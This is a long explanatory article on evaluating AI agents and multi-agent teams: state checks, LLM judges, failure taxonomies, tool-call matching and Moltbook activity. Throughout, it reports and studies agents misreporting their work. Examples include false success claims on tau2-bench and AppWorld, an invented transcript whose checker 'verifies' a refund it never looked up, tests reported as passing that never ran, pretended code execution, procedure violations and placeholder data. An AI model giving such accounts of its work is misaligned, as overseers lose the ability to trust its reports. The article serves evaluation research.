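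Liang and colleagues attributed 13 of the 80 comparisons to a gap between described and real changes, with an average gain of 14.1 points. Another seven involved what they call execution failures and gained 76.6 points on average, so they account for almost three times as many points in total as the other 13. Most of the explained rise seems to come from a few runs that collapsed when the agent had to use real tools, and a smaller part from agents that could describe a change but didn't make it properly. Some collapses may not have been the model's fault, since permissions and unstable software can also lower a score. Each model attempted each version only once, so part of the difference may be chance.

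Across all 11 models, 95.4% of the runs below the pass mark had missing, incomplete or misdirected writes to applications such as the calendar or email. The tasks required many writes to applications, so a failed run was likely to include a faulty one, and most of these runs had other faults too. One Qwen3.5-Plus run produced a good briefing on competitors and correctly resolved the contradictions between its sources. But it put the follow-up meetings in a calendar file and its notes in a text document, rather than in the calendar and notes applications, so the meetings would not have appeared on the user's calendar.

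The number of tool calls was no better as a guide. Qwen3.5-Plus made 59.3 calls per task and averaged 59.7 points, while GPT-5.4 made 21.8 and averaged 65.4. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 77.1, with 40.6 calls. A long log of tool calls, like a long conversation, is therefore not evidence of progress. But these are different models, so the figures don't show that fewer calls lead to better work.

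### An action, its effect and what the agent sees

Tool results can mislead agents as well as their readers. Suppose the operator requests a refund from the payment system and gets back "pending", which doesn't show whether the refund went through. The customer could receive 80 dollars if the operator tries again, or nothing if it moves on. The operator can avoid both errors by checking the payment record first.

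In *AGIBenchmark* (November 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues built this situation into 12 tasks, including train bookings, refunds and purchase orders. The first attempt at a key operation returned an ambiguous reply. The operation had taken effect in only one of each task's two versions, but the agent saw identical text in both.

Fifteen open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) attempted both versions and a third with clear replies, with 180 runs of each. With clear replies, the agents completed 70 runs. With ambiguous replies, they completed 67 when the operation had taken effect and only 14 when it hadn't. In 235 of the 310 runs where the ambiguous reply appeared, the agent neither successfully looked up the result nor successfully retried. The researchers made that count after seeing the results. Several of the models were weak, and three completed none of the benchmark's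 24 tasks even without ambiguous replies, so the rates are poor evidence of how the leading models would do.

Some of those 67 successes were probably luck. If the operation happened to work, an agent that never checked the result passes a state check just like one that did. The risk is greater in a team, because if the operator reports a "pending" status as "refunded", the coordinator has no reason to look again.

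Repeating a task helps separate luck from reliability. Li, Ko and colleagues ran each Thinkingbox task 20 times. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, succeeded at least once on 476 of the 507 tasks but succeeded every time on only 68. Claude Opus 5 succeeded at least once on fewer tasks, 401, but succeeded every time on 241. Passing a state check on one run therefore doesn't show that the agent would pass again.

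### Auditing the transcript of order 1182

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into reads (which look something up), writes (which change something) and messages. One of its tests checks whether the agent's claims about its actions match the recorded reads and writes. The table makes the same comparison for the invented transcript from the first section, using the log of tool calls and two invented snapshots.

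| Claim | Evidence it would need | Change found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 3, operator: the cancellation is under way | Order 1182 goes from open to cancelled | Open before, cancelled after | True |
| Message 5, operator: 40 dollars have gone back to the card | A 40-dollar refund on the payment record | None | False |
| Message 6, checker: cancellation verified | A lookup of the order after message 3 | Order cancelled, but no lookup in the log | Correct about the order, false about the check |
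| Message 6, checker: refund verified | A lookup of the payment, showing the refund | No refund and no lookup | False |
| Message 7, coordinator: an email will go out right away | An email to the customer after message 7 | None | Promise not kept |
| Message 8, coordinator: order cancelled, money returned, customer informed | All three changes | Cancellation only | One part true, two false |

One of the three requested changes happened. The snapshots show no unrequested changes, so the team did no harm beyond misleading whoever reads the summary. That reader would probably close the case, and the customer would have to write in again to get the money.

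The snapshots alone weren't enough to reach every verdict. A lookup doesn't change the database, so only the log shows that the checker never made one. The log also shows that the operator made the cancellation, while the snapshots would look the same if the coordinator had made it.

The plan in message 1, the praise in message 2 and the thanks in message 4 aren't in the table because they contain no claims about the environment. Only a replay could show whether the plan helped.

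### Correct results from a broken procedure

Suppose the shop's policy requires agents to confirm a customer's identity before a refund. A team that skips this step but makes all three changes leaves the database in the same state as a team that follows it. Cao and colleagues call this corrupt success, meaning that the final state is correct but the agent broke the required procedure. Advani points out that this can't overlap with false success, where the final state is wrong.

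Cao and colleagues looked for corrupt successes by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on tau-bench's airline and retail tasks. A language model read each transcript alongside the company policy and the correct solution. It found violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark had scored as successes, depending on the model and type of task. The models succeeded on all four attempts at 18% to 58% of tasks under the benchmark's scoring, but at only 2% to 24% when runs with violations no longer counted as successes.

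In these figures, a run also counted as flawed if the agent ignored a customer's stated preference or left a direct question unanswered, which is poor service but not always a breach of procedure. The judge, GPT-5, was also one of the models tested. Cao and colleagues examined 131 cases by hand and confirmed that the models fail in different ways. Kimi-K2-Thinking's violations, for example, mostly involved breaking or misstating company policy. The exact percentages depend on the judge, but the true share could be close to zero only if the judge were very unreliable.

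Part of the remedy is to check the event log as well as the environment's state before and after the run. *AGIBenchmark* separately scores whether the agent reached the goal, followed the rules and had evidence for what it reported. An agent that books two train tickets for the same journey and later cancels one can still reach the goal, but it breaks the rules, because the task forbids holding both at any time. An agent fails on evidence if it never ran the tests on the version of the code it submitted, even if that code passes every hidden test. Comparing only the before and after states would count both runs as successes.

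### When the checker is wrong

A state check is a program, so it can contain mistakes. In the cases they reviewed, Cao and colleagues found tau-bench tasks whose definitions left out valid solutions, and others whose scoring signals contradicted each other. Quirks of the simulated customers also sometimes produced accidental successes. Generating tasks automatically doesn't remove the problem. In *STAGE-Claw*, a language model wrote each task and its verifier, and another agent then checked them. The tasks needed an average of 2.67 rounds of repair, and human reviewers still rejected six of the 46 that came through.

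One way to find such errors is to write the checker twice. Zhu, Wang and colleagues had an AI assistant write a second scorer from the task descriptions, then compared it with the first on all 1,080 runs. The two scorers agreed on every goal but disagreed on 12 marks for rules or evidence, and in three of those the original had been too lenient. This is reassuring about simple programming errors, but the same assistant had also helped build the first scorer. If it misread a task description the same way both times, the comparison would not reveal the mistake.

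### Work that leaves no trace

Much useful work, such as reading files, comparing documents, ruling out explanations and answering questions, changes nothing that a snapshot records. In 477 of the 507 Thinkingbox tasks, the verifier does not check the agent's final message to the customer. Li, Ko and colleagues accept that an agent could therefore make the correct change, describe it wrongly and still pass. They chose this design to keep a language model's judgement out of the score. They use such a judgement only in the other 30 tasks, where the wording matters, for instance because the agent must not reveal confidential information about a hotel.

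Sometimes an agent is right not to make a requested change. In one insurance task, a customer asks for more time to pay. Customers of her type may have at most two extensions in twelve months. The agent looks up her history, sees that she has had two, and grants a third. The state check correctly fails it. But if the check required only that no extension be granted, an agent that did nothing would pass, as would one that looked up the rule and explained it. Li, Ko and colleagues guard against this by making sure that an agent that does nothing fails every task. Outside a benchmark, a person has to read the log and the reply to tell a justified refusal from idleness.

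### Real changes without value, and goals without a target

An agent can make a real change to the environment that has no value. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) includes a run in which an agent needed staff details for a project plan but couldn't work the company's chat program, so it decided to assume typical roles and salaries and write a file of placeholder data. This run would pass a check that the file exists, and it would fail a check against the real figures only if the designer had thought to include them. Similarly, a project's maintainers might reject code that passes its tests.

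State checks also require someone to know the right answer beforehand. For this reason, Thinkingbox leaves out cases with several defensible resolutions, and Xu and colleagues left out creative work such as thinking up new products. If a team's goal is to attract visitors to a website or organise an event, there is no list of required changes to compare with. An observer can still compare two snapshots and find, say, a new web page, 40 sent emails and a spreadsheet, but someone has to judge whether any of it served the goal.

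## Whether people and models can tell from the transcript alone

A state check requires access to the environment and a list of what should have changed. Someone reading logs often has neither, and a company that handles thousands of conversations a day can't look up every refund by hand. Many developers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that reads a transcript or a finished product and grades it. Judges are good at narrow factual questions, such as whether an agent ran a particular tool, but much worse at telling from a conversation whether a task succeeded or a given step helped.

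### How often agents claim success falsely

Advani counted false successes in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, the customer-service test that scores agents by the final state of the database. The runs covered eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and 1,730 runs failed. A program sorted the failures by searching each agent's last message for set phrases. Wording like "successfully" or "has been" marked a false success, and wording like "I cannot" or "unable to process" marked an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous.

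| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 616 runs | 753 runs | 361 runs |

The percentages are shares of the failures. False successes made up only 6% of all runs, and if every successful run also ended with a confident message, about 93% of the confident messages were true. A reader who believes them all will usually be right, and so has little reason to look for the exceptions.

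False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures but 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is trained to reason at length before it answers, and in its false successes that reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked but no check of whether it had.

In telecom, the simulated customer can also act on the environment and see whether a repair worked. Advani suggests that this independent check may discourage false claims, but treats this as a hypothesis because only one domain works this way. Missed phrases don't explain the low rate, which would be only 21% even if every ambiguous telecom run were a false success. But telecom tasks involve fixing devices, not issuing refunds, and that could also affect the rate.

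Advani repeated the count on AppWorld, where the coding agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field, so there was no need to search for phrases. Agents reported "success" in 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs in which they reported a status. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, so this rate describes older models. It also covers only two of the four agent designs in the data, because agents of the other two never wrote "fail". The agents in the count reported success 2,014 times in all, and about 71% of those reports were false.

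### What the judges scored

Advani next had five language models read tau2-bench transcripts, judge whether the agent had completed the task, and rate their confidence. Advani scored them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5, and ranking every pair correctly scores 1.

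Suppose a judge gives three false successes suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two true successes scores of 0.5 and 0.2. Matching each false success with each true one makes six pairs. The false success has the higher score in every pair except 0.3 against 0.5, so the judge ranks five of the six correctly and its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

The table shows three of the six ways in which Advani presented the transcripts.

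| Judge | Full transcript | Last message removed | Full transcript and task specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | Not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | Not tested |

No judge scored above 0.65 under any prompt. With roughly 100 runs of each kind, chance could move a score by about 0.08 in either direction, so most of these results are hard to distinguish from guessing.

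Advani's explanation is that judges take confident closing language as evidence of completion. Comparing false successes with honest failures gives some support for this. Neither kind of run completed the task, so a judge that recognized this would have no reason to rank one above the other and would score about 0.5. The judges scored between 0.18 and 0.30, which means they usually rated the false successes as more complete. However, agents that claim success may have got further with the task, which could also explain the scores.

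In a small experiment to isolate the effect of wording, GPT-4o rewrote the last message of honest failures to claim success and left the tool calls unchanged. For example, "I'm unable to process this refund" became a message saying that the refund had gone through. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs. Wording alone can therefore mislead a judge, but it can't explain all of the judges' errors, because they still performed poorly when the last message was missing.

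Missing information may also be part of the explanation. The judges saw text, not the database, and a transcript doesn't always show which changes a task required. When Advani added the task specification, which lists the expected actions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 0.576 to 0.632 and GPT-4o from 0.488 to 0.529. These same-prompt comparisons suggest that the specification may have helped a little, although the gains are within the range of chance. Advani instead compares Sonnet's 0.632 with the 0.640 it scored under a different prompt, and concludes that judges have the information but fail to use it. Even with the specification, 0.632 is a weak score.

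### Counting words

Advani also trained simple classifiers to separate false successes from true ones. These classifiers count the words and two-word phrases in a transcript, give more weight to those that appear in few transcripts, and learn which ones are associated with false success. The most informative words and phrases included "has been", "successfully" and "refund of". On tasks that were not in the training data, one of these classifiers scored 0.83, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

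An obvious worry is circularity, because search phrases in the last message had defined the false successes in the first place. Advani offers several controls:

- A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.
- Removing the classifier's 30 most informative phrases changed its score only from 0.940 to 0.939.
- A classifier that saw everything except the last message scored 0.924, against 0.934 for one that saw only the last message.

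These controls make it unlikely that the classifier just rediscovered the search phrases. But the phrase-removal test let the same tasks appear in both training and test data, so the classifier could have learned which tasks tend to go wrong. The controls also don't address a weakness in the labels, which record what the agent said and whether the run failed but don't check the agent's claim against the tool log. An agent that falsely claimed to have issued a refund gets the same label as one that issued the refund, truthfully said so, and missed some other requirement.

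The mixture of domains probably helped the classifier. Telecom accounts for 44% of the successful runs but only about 2% of the false successes (15 of 616). A classifier that only recognised telecom conversations would therefore score about 0.71 on the whole collection. On the judges' sample, which Advani tried to balance across domains, the classifier still scored 0.834, so it must have learned more than how to recognise telecom. But when Advani trained classifiers on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, they averaged between 0.66 and 0.70, only slightly better than the best judge. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest classifier rose to 0.83.

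Advani's comparison of the classifier with the best judge isn't valid, because the reported figures imply that false successes were much more common in the judge's sample. Advani reports that if people review the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the judge finds 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were correct, or 5 per 100 runs. If those were 72% of the false successes, there were about 7 per 100 runs in total. For the judge, 58% of the flags were correct, or 5.8 per 100 runs. If those were 13% of the false successes, there were about 45 per 100 runs, and even a perfect judge that flagged 10 runs in 100 would find only 22% of them. The AUROC scores indicate that the classifier is probably still better where it has training data, but not by the factor of four to eight that Advani claims.

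The rewriting experiment also looks worse for the classifier than Advani suggests. All 50 rewritten messages claimed success for a task that had failed, so a good detector should have flagged nearly all of them. The classifier's verdict changed to "false success" on only 10.

### Why the AppWorld result shows less than it seems to

On AppWorld, the best judge scored 0.54 and the best classifier 0.95, but the judges' score doesn't show how often they answered correctly. They were asked whether the agent had completed its task, and their sample contained 100 false successes, 100 honest failures and no successful runs, so the correct answer was always "no". A judge that answered "no" to all 200 with equal confidence would have been right every time and scored 0.5.

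The judges also had little to read, because the AppWorld transcripts in this test were only lists of calls, such as reading a shopping cart or requesting a payment, without the details sent or the results returned. A list like this doesn't show whether an agent paid the right friend the right amount. In one version, the judges didn't know what the task was either.

The classifier was also given only failed runs, so its score of 0.95 shows that the pattern of calls is a good guide to whether an agent will report its failure. It doesn't show that the classifier can find failed runs. Agents that read a lot and changed little tended to claim success, while those that retried an order several times tended to report failure.

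Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 0.27 and 0.37, well below 0.5, so it consistently rated the false successes as more complete. Advani thinks judges treated long, complex sequences of calls as a sign of completion. If so, activity raised their ratings, as confident wording did on tau2-bench.

### Seeing completion and seeing progress

Judges have done much better when they could see the results of each action. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a Linux desktop with a mouse and keyboard. They split 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, each dependent on the one before. In a task to add a closing slide to a presentation, for example, the subgoals might be to open the file, create the slide, change its title and save the file.

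For each step an agent took, people labelled which subgoal it was aimed at, whether that subgoal was achievable, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. Language models then labelled the same steps from the agent's stated reasoning, its actions and a screenshot for each step. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the best overall score of the models, to a second person who labelled the steps independently. The scores are macro-F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and gives rare labels as much weight as common ones.

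| Question about each step | Second person | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal was it aimed at? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Was the subgoal achievable? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Did the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Did it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The completion score somewhat overstates the judge's accuracy, because it counts only steps where the judge was already right about progress. A separate comparison without this filter covered whether each subgoal was complete by the end of the run. The judge agreed with the human labels on 94.1% of subgoals, and the second person agreed with them on 95.6%.

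Completion is easier to judge than progress because it leaves a visible result, such as a new slide. Progress depends on how a step contributes to a result that doesn't exist yet. A click that opens a menu may lead to the right option or to a dead end, and the screenshot looks the same in both cases. The annotators' instructions made progress even harder to judge because they counted only observable, meaningful advances, not mere attempts. Checking something twice was not progress, but checking it once could be if it revealed a mistake that changed what the agent did next. To apply that rule, a reader has to consider what would have happened without the check.

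Some steps have no clear answer, such as an edit Wang and colleagues mention that adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug. Ambiguity explains only a small part of the gap, though, because two people working separately agreed with each other far more closely than the judge agreed with either standard of correctness taken from the labels. Extra reasoning helped a little, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's progress score from 69.5 with no reasoning to 74.7 with the most.

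The human labels also give a rare estimate of how many steps are unproductive. Only 59.8% of steps made progress on a subgoal. The rest include attempts at subgoals that the computer's set-up made impossible, so not all of them were the agent's fault. In one run, Claude Opus 5 took 59 steps unrelated to its goal. *OSWorld-Pro* notes that such episodes can occur in runs that complete every subgoal, and a check of the final state would give those runs a full score.

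*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In all three settings it tested, automatic judges agreed with people less about the process than about the outcome.

The judges in *OSWorld-Pro* recognised completion much better than Advani's did, but it's hard to say exactly why. They were newer models, had screenshots, and assessed small subgoals stated in advance. The agents also weren't trying to reassure a customer. Any of these differences could explain the better results, but the screenshots seem especially important because they let a judge see part of the environment state.

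### How well people do

The human labels in *OSWorld-Pro* were accurate, but annotators had to pass tests before joining, and each spent 5 to 20 hours on a single task. Hardly anyone who supervises agents can read a transcript that carefully.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested people under more ordinary conditions, in three studies where users checked the work of an agent that answers questions by operating a computer. With a standard display of the agent's steps and summaries, users missed small errors with large consequences. Designs that drew attention to the steps gave useful context but could also give people a reason to trust the agent too much. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

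Even expert labels contain mistakes. *The Art of Building Verifiers* had an expert recheck 30 runs that people had labelled as successes for an earlier benchmark, AgentRewardBench, and eight turned out to be failures. In one, the agent had to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot. A judge that agrees with people will sometimes share such errors, so high agreement doesn't guarantee that the judge is right.

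### Naming what went wrong in a team

Readers can also look for specific kinds of failure instead of giving a single verdict. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a list of 14 ways teams of agents go wrong. Experts closely read 150 transcripts, named the problems they found and refined the definitions. A language model then applied the list to more than 1,600 transcripts from seven multi-agent systems.

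To measure how consistently people used the labels, the team calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The human annotators reached a kappa of 0.88. The language model agreed with the experts 94% of the time, for a kappa of 0.77.

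The table lists all 14 failure modes. The last column, which is not part of MAST, roughly indicates which modes involve activity that looks like work but doesn't advance the task.

| Group | Failure mode | Empty activity? |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | Not necessarily |
| | Disobeying the agent's assigned role | Not necessarily |
| | Repeating finished steps | Yes |
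| | Losing the conversation history | Often leads to repeated work |
| | Not recognising when to stop | Yes |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation | Often leads to repeated work |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | Not necessarily |
| | Drifting away from the task | Often |
| | Withholding information | No |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | Yes, for the ignored message |
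| | Reasoning that doesn't match the action | Often |
| Verification | Stopping too early | No, but the agent may claim success |
| | Checking too little or not at all | Yes, if the agent reports a full check |
| | Checking incorrectly | Often |

Several of these match examples from earlier sections. The agents in *CAMEL* that endlessly exchanged thanks and goodbyes didn't recognise when to stop. A flake reply states an intention, but no matching action follows. The checker's "Verified" in the order 1182 transcript is an example of checking too little or not at all.

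Labeling a problem in a run does not establish that it caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compared failed and successful runs by agents carrying out investigations. Incorrect verification separated the two groups best. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. If half of all runs succeed, a run with this label has about an 82% chance of having failed with Gemini but only 65% with GPT-OSS. Part of the association also comes from the definition, because a check that approves a wrong answer counts as incorrect, while an equally careless check of a right answer may go unnoticed.

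*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that can consult stronger models, applied MAST only to failed runs. On software tasks, problems with verification remained common. Agents also often ignored advice if they hadn't chosen when to ask for it, so a consultation that appears in a transcript may have contributed nothing.

MAST doesn't suit every team, because it came from systems whose agents share a workspace and a coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) proposes another list of failures for agents that work for different people and have their own private information. The list leaves out repeated steps and lost history, because they presuppose a shared process. It adds "undiscovered capability", which has no counterpart in MAST, and includes "delegation without integration", which the paper equates with ignoring another agent's input.

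Assigning a cause to a failure is harder still when the run shows no error. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing multi-agent systems, found that failed runs often finished without an error message. Several judges given the same final response and the correct answer disagreed about the detailed cause of the failure.

### Matching claims to tool calls

A much narrower and more dependable check is to look for a successful tool call that could have performed each action an agent claims to have completed. The operator's refund claim in the order 1182 transcript fails this check because the log contains no refund call. A reader can see this without access to the payment system or an opinion about how well the team worked.

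Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give real examples from coding sessions. One agent reported "All tests pass", but it had only searched the text of the test files and never run a test. Another said it had pushed its changes to a remote server, but the log ended with commands that only display the state of the files. They also found precise counts that the sessions didn't support, such as a claim of 62 new tests in a session with a handful of edits.

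Unsupported claims can lead to real actions. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent booking a trip. It clicked on the page and announced that it could see the reservation details, but it hadn't taken the snapshot it needed to see the result. It then created two calendar events with flight times and the status "confirmed". A comparison of the calendar before and after would show those events, which could make the booking look genuine. In another of the paper's tests, a judge that read the tool calls noticed that an agent's welcome email promised an attached handbook but had no attachment.

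*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into a judge's instructions. The judge receives the conversation and, where available, a program's report on which tools the agent called. It must flag the agent for claiming to have booked, sent, updated or cancelled something without an earlier successful call. It doesn't flag the agent for saying it is transferring the customer to a person unless a transfer tool exists, and it treats a call that visibly failed as a different kind of error.

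Tool calls alone weren't enough to show good service in that study. One small model, Ministral 8B, passed a mechanical check of its tool use in 86.8% of conversations, but passed the judges' full assessment in only 10.8% on average. That assessment also covered whether the agent had resolved the request and followed company policy. The judges disagreed in their assessments, and GPT-5.4's pass rate ranged from 33.8% with the strictest judge to 58.6% with the most lenient. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict 84.2% of the time on average, but most conversations failed, so they would have agreed on about two-thirds by chance. The average kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.524. Laskar and colleagues had no human verdicts for comparison, so the study can't show which judge was right.

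Breaking an assessment into small factual questions seems to help. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested a team in which one agent planned research and another carried it out with tools. The study used 133 yes-or-no questions across 20 tasks, such as whether the team had used a code interpreter to add up some numbers. A judge that read the entire transcript, including tool calls, matched human answers between 94% and 99% of the time. The study is small, and someone had to know the proper procedure for each task in advance.

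One task asked how many points Formula 1 drivers over 28 had scored in a particular race. A team using o3-mini pretended to run code, which the questions exposed. A team using GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 out of 100 for procedure but gave the wrong answer. A team using GPT-4.1 gave the right answer but scored 84, losing points because it added the numbers without the required tool. A judge can therefore confirm that a team followed the procedure without knowing whether it solved the problem.

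Some checks don't need a judge. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), each claim must cite a specific event, file or program output. Software checks whether the named tool ran, what inputs the agent gave it and whether the change appears in the final state. It rejects claims that fail and sends only those that need interpretation to a language model. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software around the agent issues a signed receipt for every tool call. If an agent reports five search results and the receipt shows three, the mismatch is plain, and a claim based on an invented call has no receipt to support it.

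Evidence about an agent's actions helps judges confirm true claims as well as catch false ones. *trajectory-judge* (2026) gave some judges only the customer's goal and the agent's final answer. A judge given only this information had a false-alarm rate of 33%, even though the instructions said that an unverifiable claim was not evidence of an error.

Matching can't catch an agent that doesn't mention work it left undone. Smyth and colleagues found that 59% to 96% of incomplete file reviews, depending on the model, misled the reader, some by never mentioning the gap. A matching call also doesn't prove that the action was useful, or even that it worked, as the ambiguous replies in *AGIBenchmark* showed.

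The log can be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case where an agent's signed log passes every test for tampering and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the extra email by a route that its log didn't cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The paper classes that email as "undecidable" until another record identifies the sender.

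## Agent-only social platforms and simulated societies

When an agent has a job to do, a reader can check its claims against its tool calls. On a social network or in a simulated town, nobody has asked the agents for anything specific, so there is no requested result to check for, such as a refund or a list of required changes. "Work" can then only mean giving one another useful information or producing something together, such as a market that responds to demand. Researchers who looked for this in large populations mostly found less of it than the volume of activity suggests. It is much harder to tell whether the agents, their owners or the platform is responsible.

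### Moltbook and its timer

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities, much as people do on Reddit. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026), an agent's owner runs OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps the agent going in the background, and installs a file of instructions from Moltbook. Every 30 minutes, the agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The feed can therefore be busy just because the timers are running, even if no agent had anything to say.

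Shekkizhar and Earle (2026), in *Interaction Theater*, analysed 800,730 posts and 3,530,443 comments from the first three weeks. The 22,651 agents that wrote the comments mostly did not repeat a template. They tested this by compressing pairs of comments from the same agent, since two near-copies compress to little more than the size of one. Among agents with at least ten comments, 67.5% varied their text a great deal and only 3.6% largely repeated themselves. Someone reading one agent's comments in a row would probably think it was taking part in many different discussions.

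### Does a comment respond to its post?

To find out, Shekkizhar and Earle measured specificity, which is a comment's overlap with its own post minus its average overlap with ten random posts:

specificity = J(comment, own post) − average J(comment, random post)

J is the Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct content words two texts share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Content words exclude common words such as "the" and "after".

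An invented post has six content words, which are backup, failed, Tuesday, night, database and corrupted. A comment reads, "Which database? Mine failed after an update." Its content words are database, failed and update. The two texts share two of their seven distinct words, so J is 2/7, or 0.29. If the comment's average overlap with random posts is 0.02, its specificity is 0.27. A real Moltbook comment, "Great insight! Everyone follow and upvote!", shares no words with this post, so it would score zero, or below zero if some of the random posts contained "follow".

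In a sample of about 50,000 comments, 65% had no distinguishing vocabulary in common with their post, and 56% shared no content words with it. But word counts miss some relevant comments. "I doubt that would survive an outage" could be a sharp reply to a post about payment networks without repeating any of its words. Shekkizhar and Earle therefore repeated the measurement with embeddings, which compare texts by meaning. Of the comments that shared no content words with their post, 29% were still meaningfully closer to it than to random posts. The other 71%, about 40% of the whole sample, give a safer estimate of how many comments could have appeared under any post, although some comments outside that group were probably generic too.

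Specificity also rose with length. Short comments dominate Moltbook, and the longer ones more often took up a particular claim in the post.

A specific comment shows that its author probably took in the post, but it doesn't show positive listening, which would mean that the comment changed what a reader did next. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 6.7 million comments over 40 days and found that 91.4% of post authors never returned to their own threads. Those post authors could still have read the comments and acted on them elsewhere, but nothing in the public record would show it.

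### Does the fifteenth comment add anything?

Information gain is the share of words or word sequences in a comment that appear in no earlier comment in the thread. Suppose the only earlier comment is "the backup failed because the disk was full", and the next is "the disk was full again". One of its five words, "again", is new, so the gain is 0.2. Of its four two-word sequences, only "full again" is new, so the gain measured on two-word sequences is 0.25.

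Shekkizhar and Earle averaged this over 20,000 posts with at least five comments:

| Comment | New words | New two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 82.2% | 92.4% |
| 5th | 63.2% | 84.4% |
| 15th | 32.3% | 53.9% |
| 30th | 9.7% | 18.4% |

They conclude that by the fifteenth comment, about two-thirds of what each agent writes has already been said. The figures don't quite support that, because a comment can make a new point using mostly old words. If the second comment in the example were "the disk was not full", the gain in words would again be 0.2, but the comment would contradict the first and might save someone from buying a new disk. More than half of the two-word sequences in the fifteenth comment were also still new.

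Any discussion also uses up common words as it goes on, so the curve would fall on a human forum too, though the data don't show whether it would fall more slowly. The later rows describe unusual posts, because the median post had four comments and fewer than 5% reached thirty. One agent commented 1,002 times under a single post. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), which uses Moltbook as its all-AI reference, caps each thread at 60 comments to stop long threads from dominating the statistics.

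### How much of it is spam?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted 2,000 comments into six categories. It labelled 28.0% as spam, 22.2% as off-topic, 16.7% as self-promotion, 13.2% as substantive, 11.5% as on-topic and 8.2% as generic praise.

These rates describe the sample, not the whole platform. Shekkizhar and Earle chose 500 comments with high specificity, 1,000 with zero and 500 with negative specificity, so three-quarters of the sample didn't match their posts, compared with 65% of all comments by their own figures. The sample can be roughly reweighted by treating the high-specificity group as representative of all comments with positive specificity. Spam made up 32.3% of the zero group and 42.6% of the negative group, which implies about 5% in the high group. The spam rate for all comments is then between 23% and 29%, depending on how the 65% divides between zero and negative, so the original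 spam figure is reasonably close, though partly by luck. The substantive share rises from 13% to about 17%, which is probably too high because mildly specific comments are likely to be less substantive than highly specific ones.

The labels are a bigger source of doubt. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged 200 of the same comments, the two models chose the same category for 66.5% of them, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.557. Both models come from Anthropic and may make the same mistakes, and no person labelled a sample for comparison.

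### Comparisons with human forums

*Interaction Theater* found that only 5% of comments were replies to other comments. This figure is hard to interpret because the paper has no human forum for comparison, and people also post without responding to one another.

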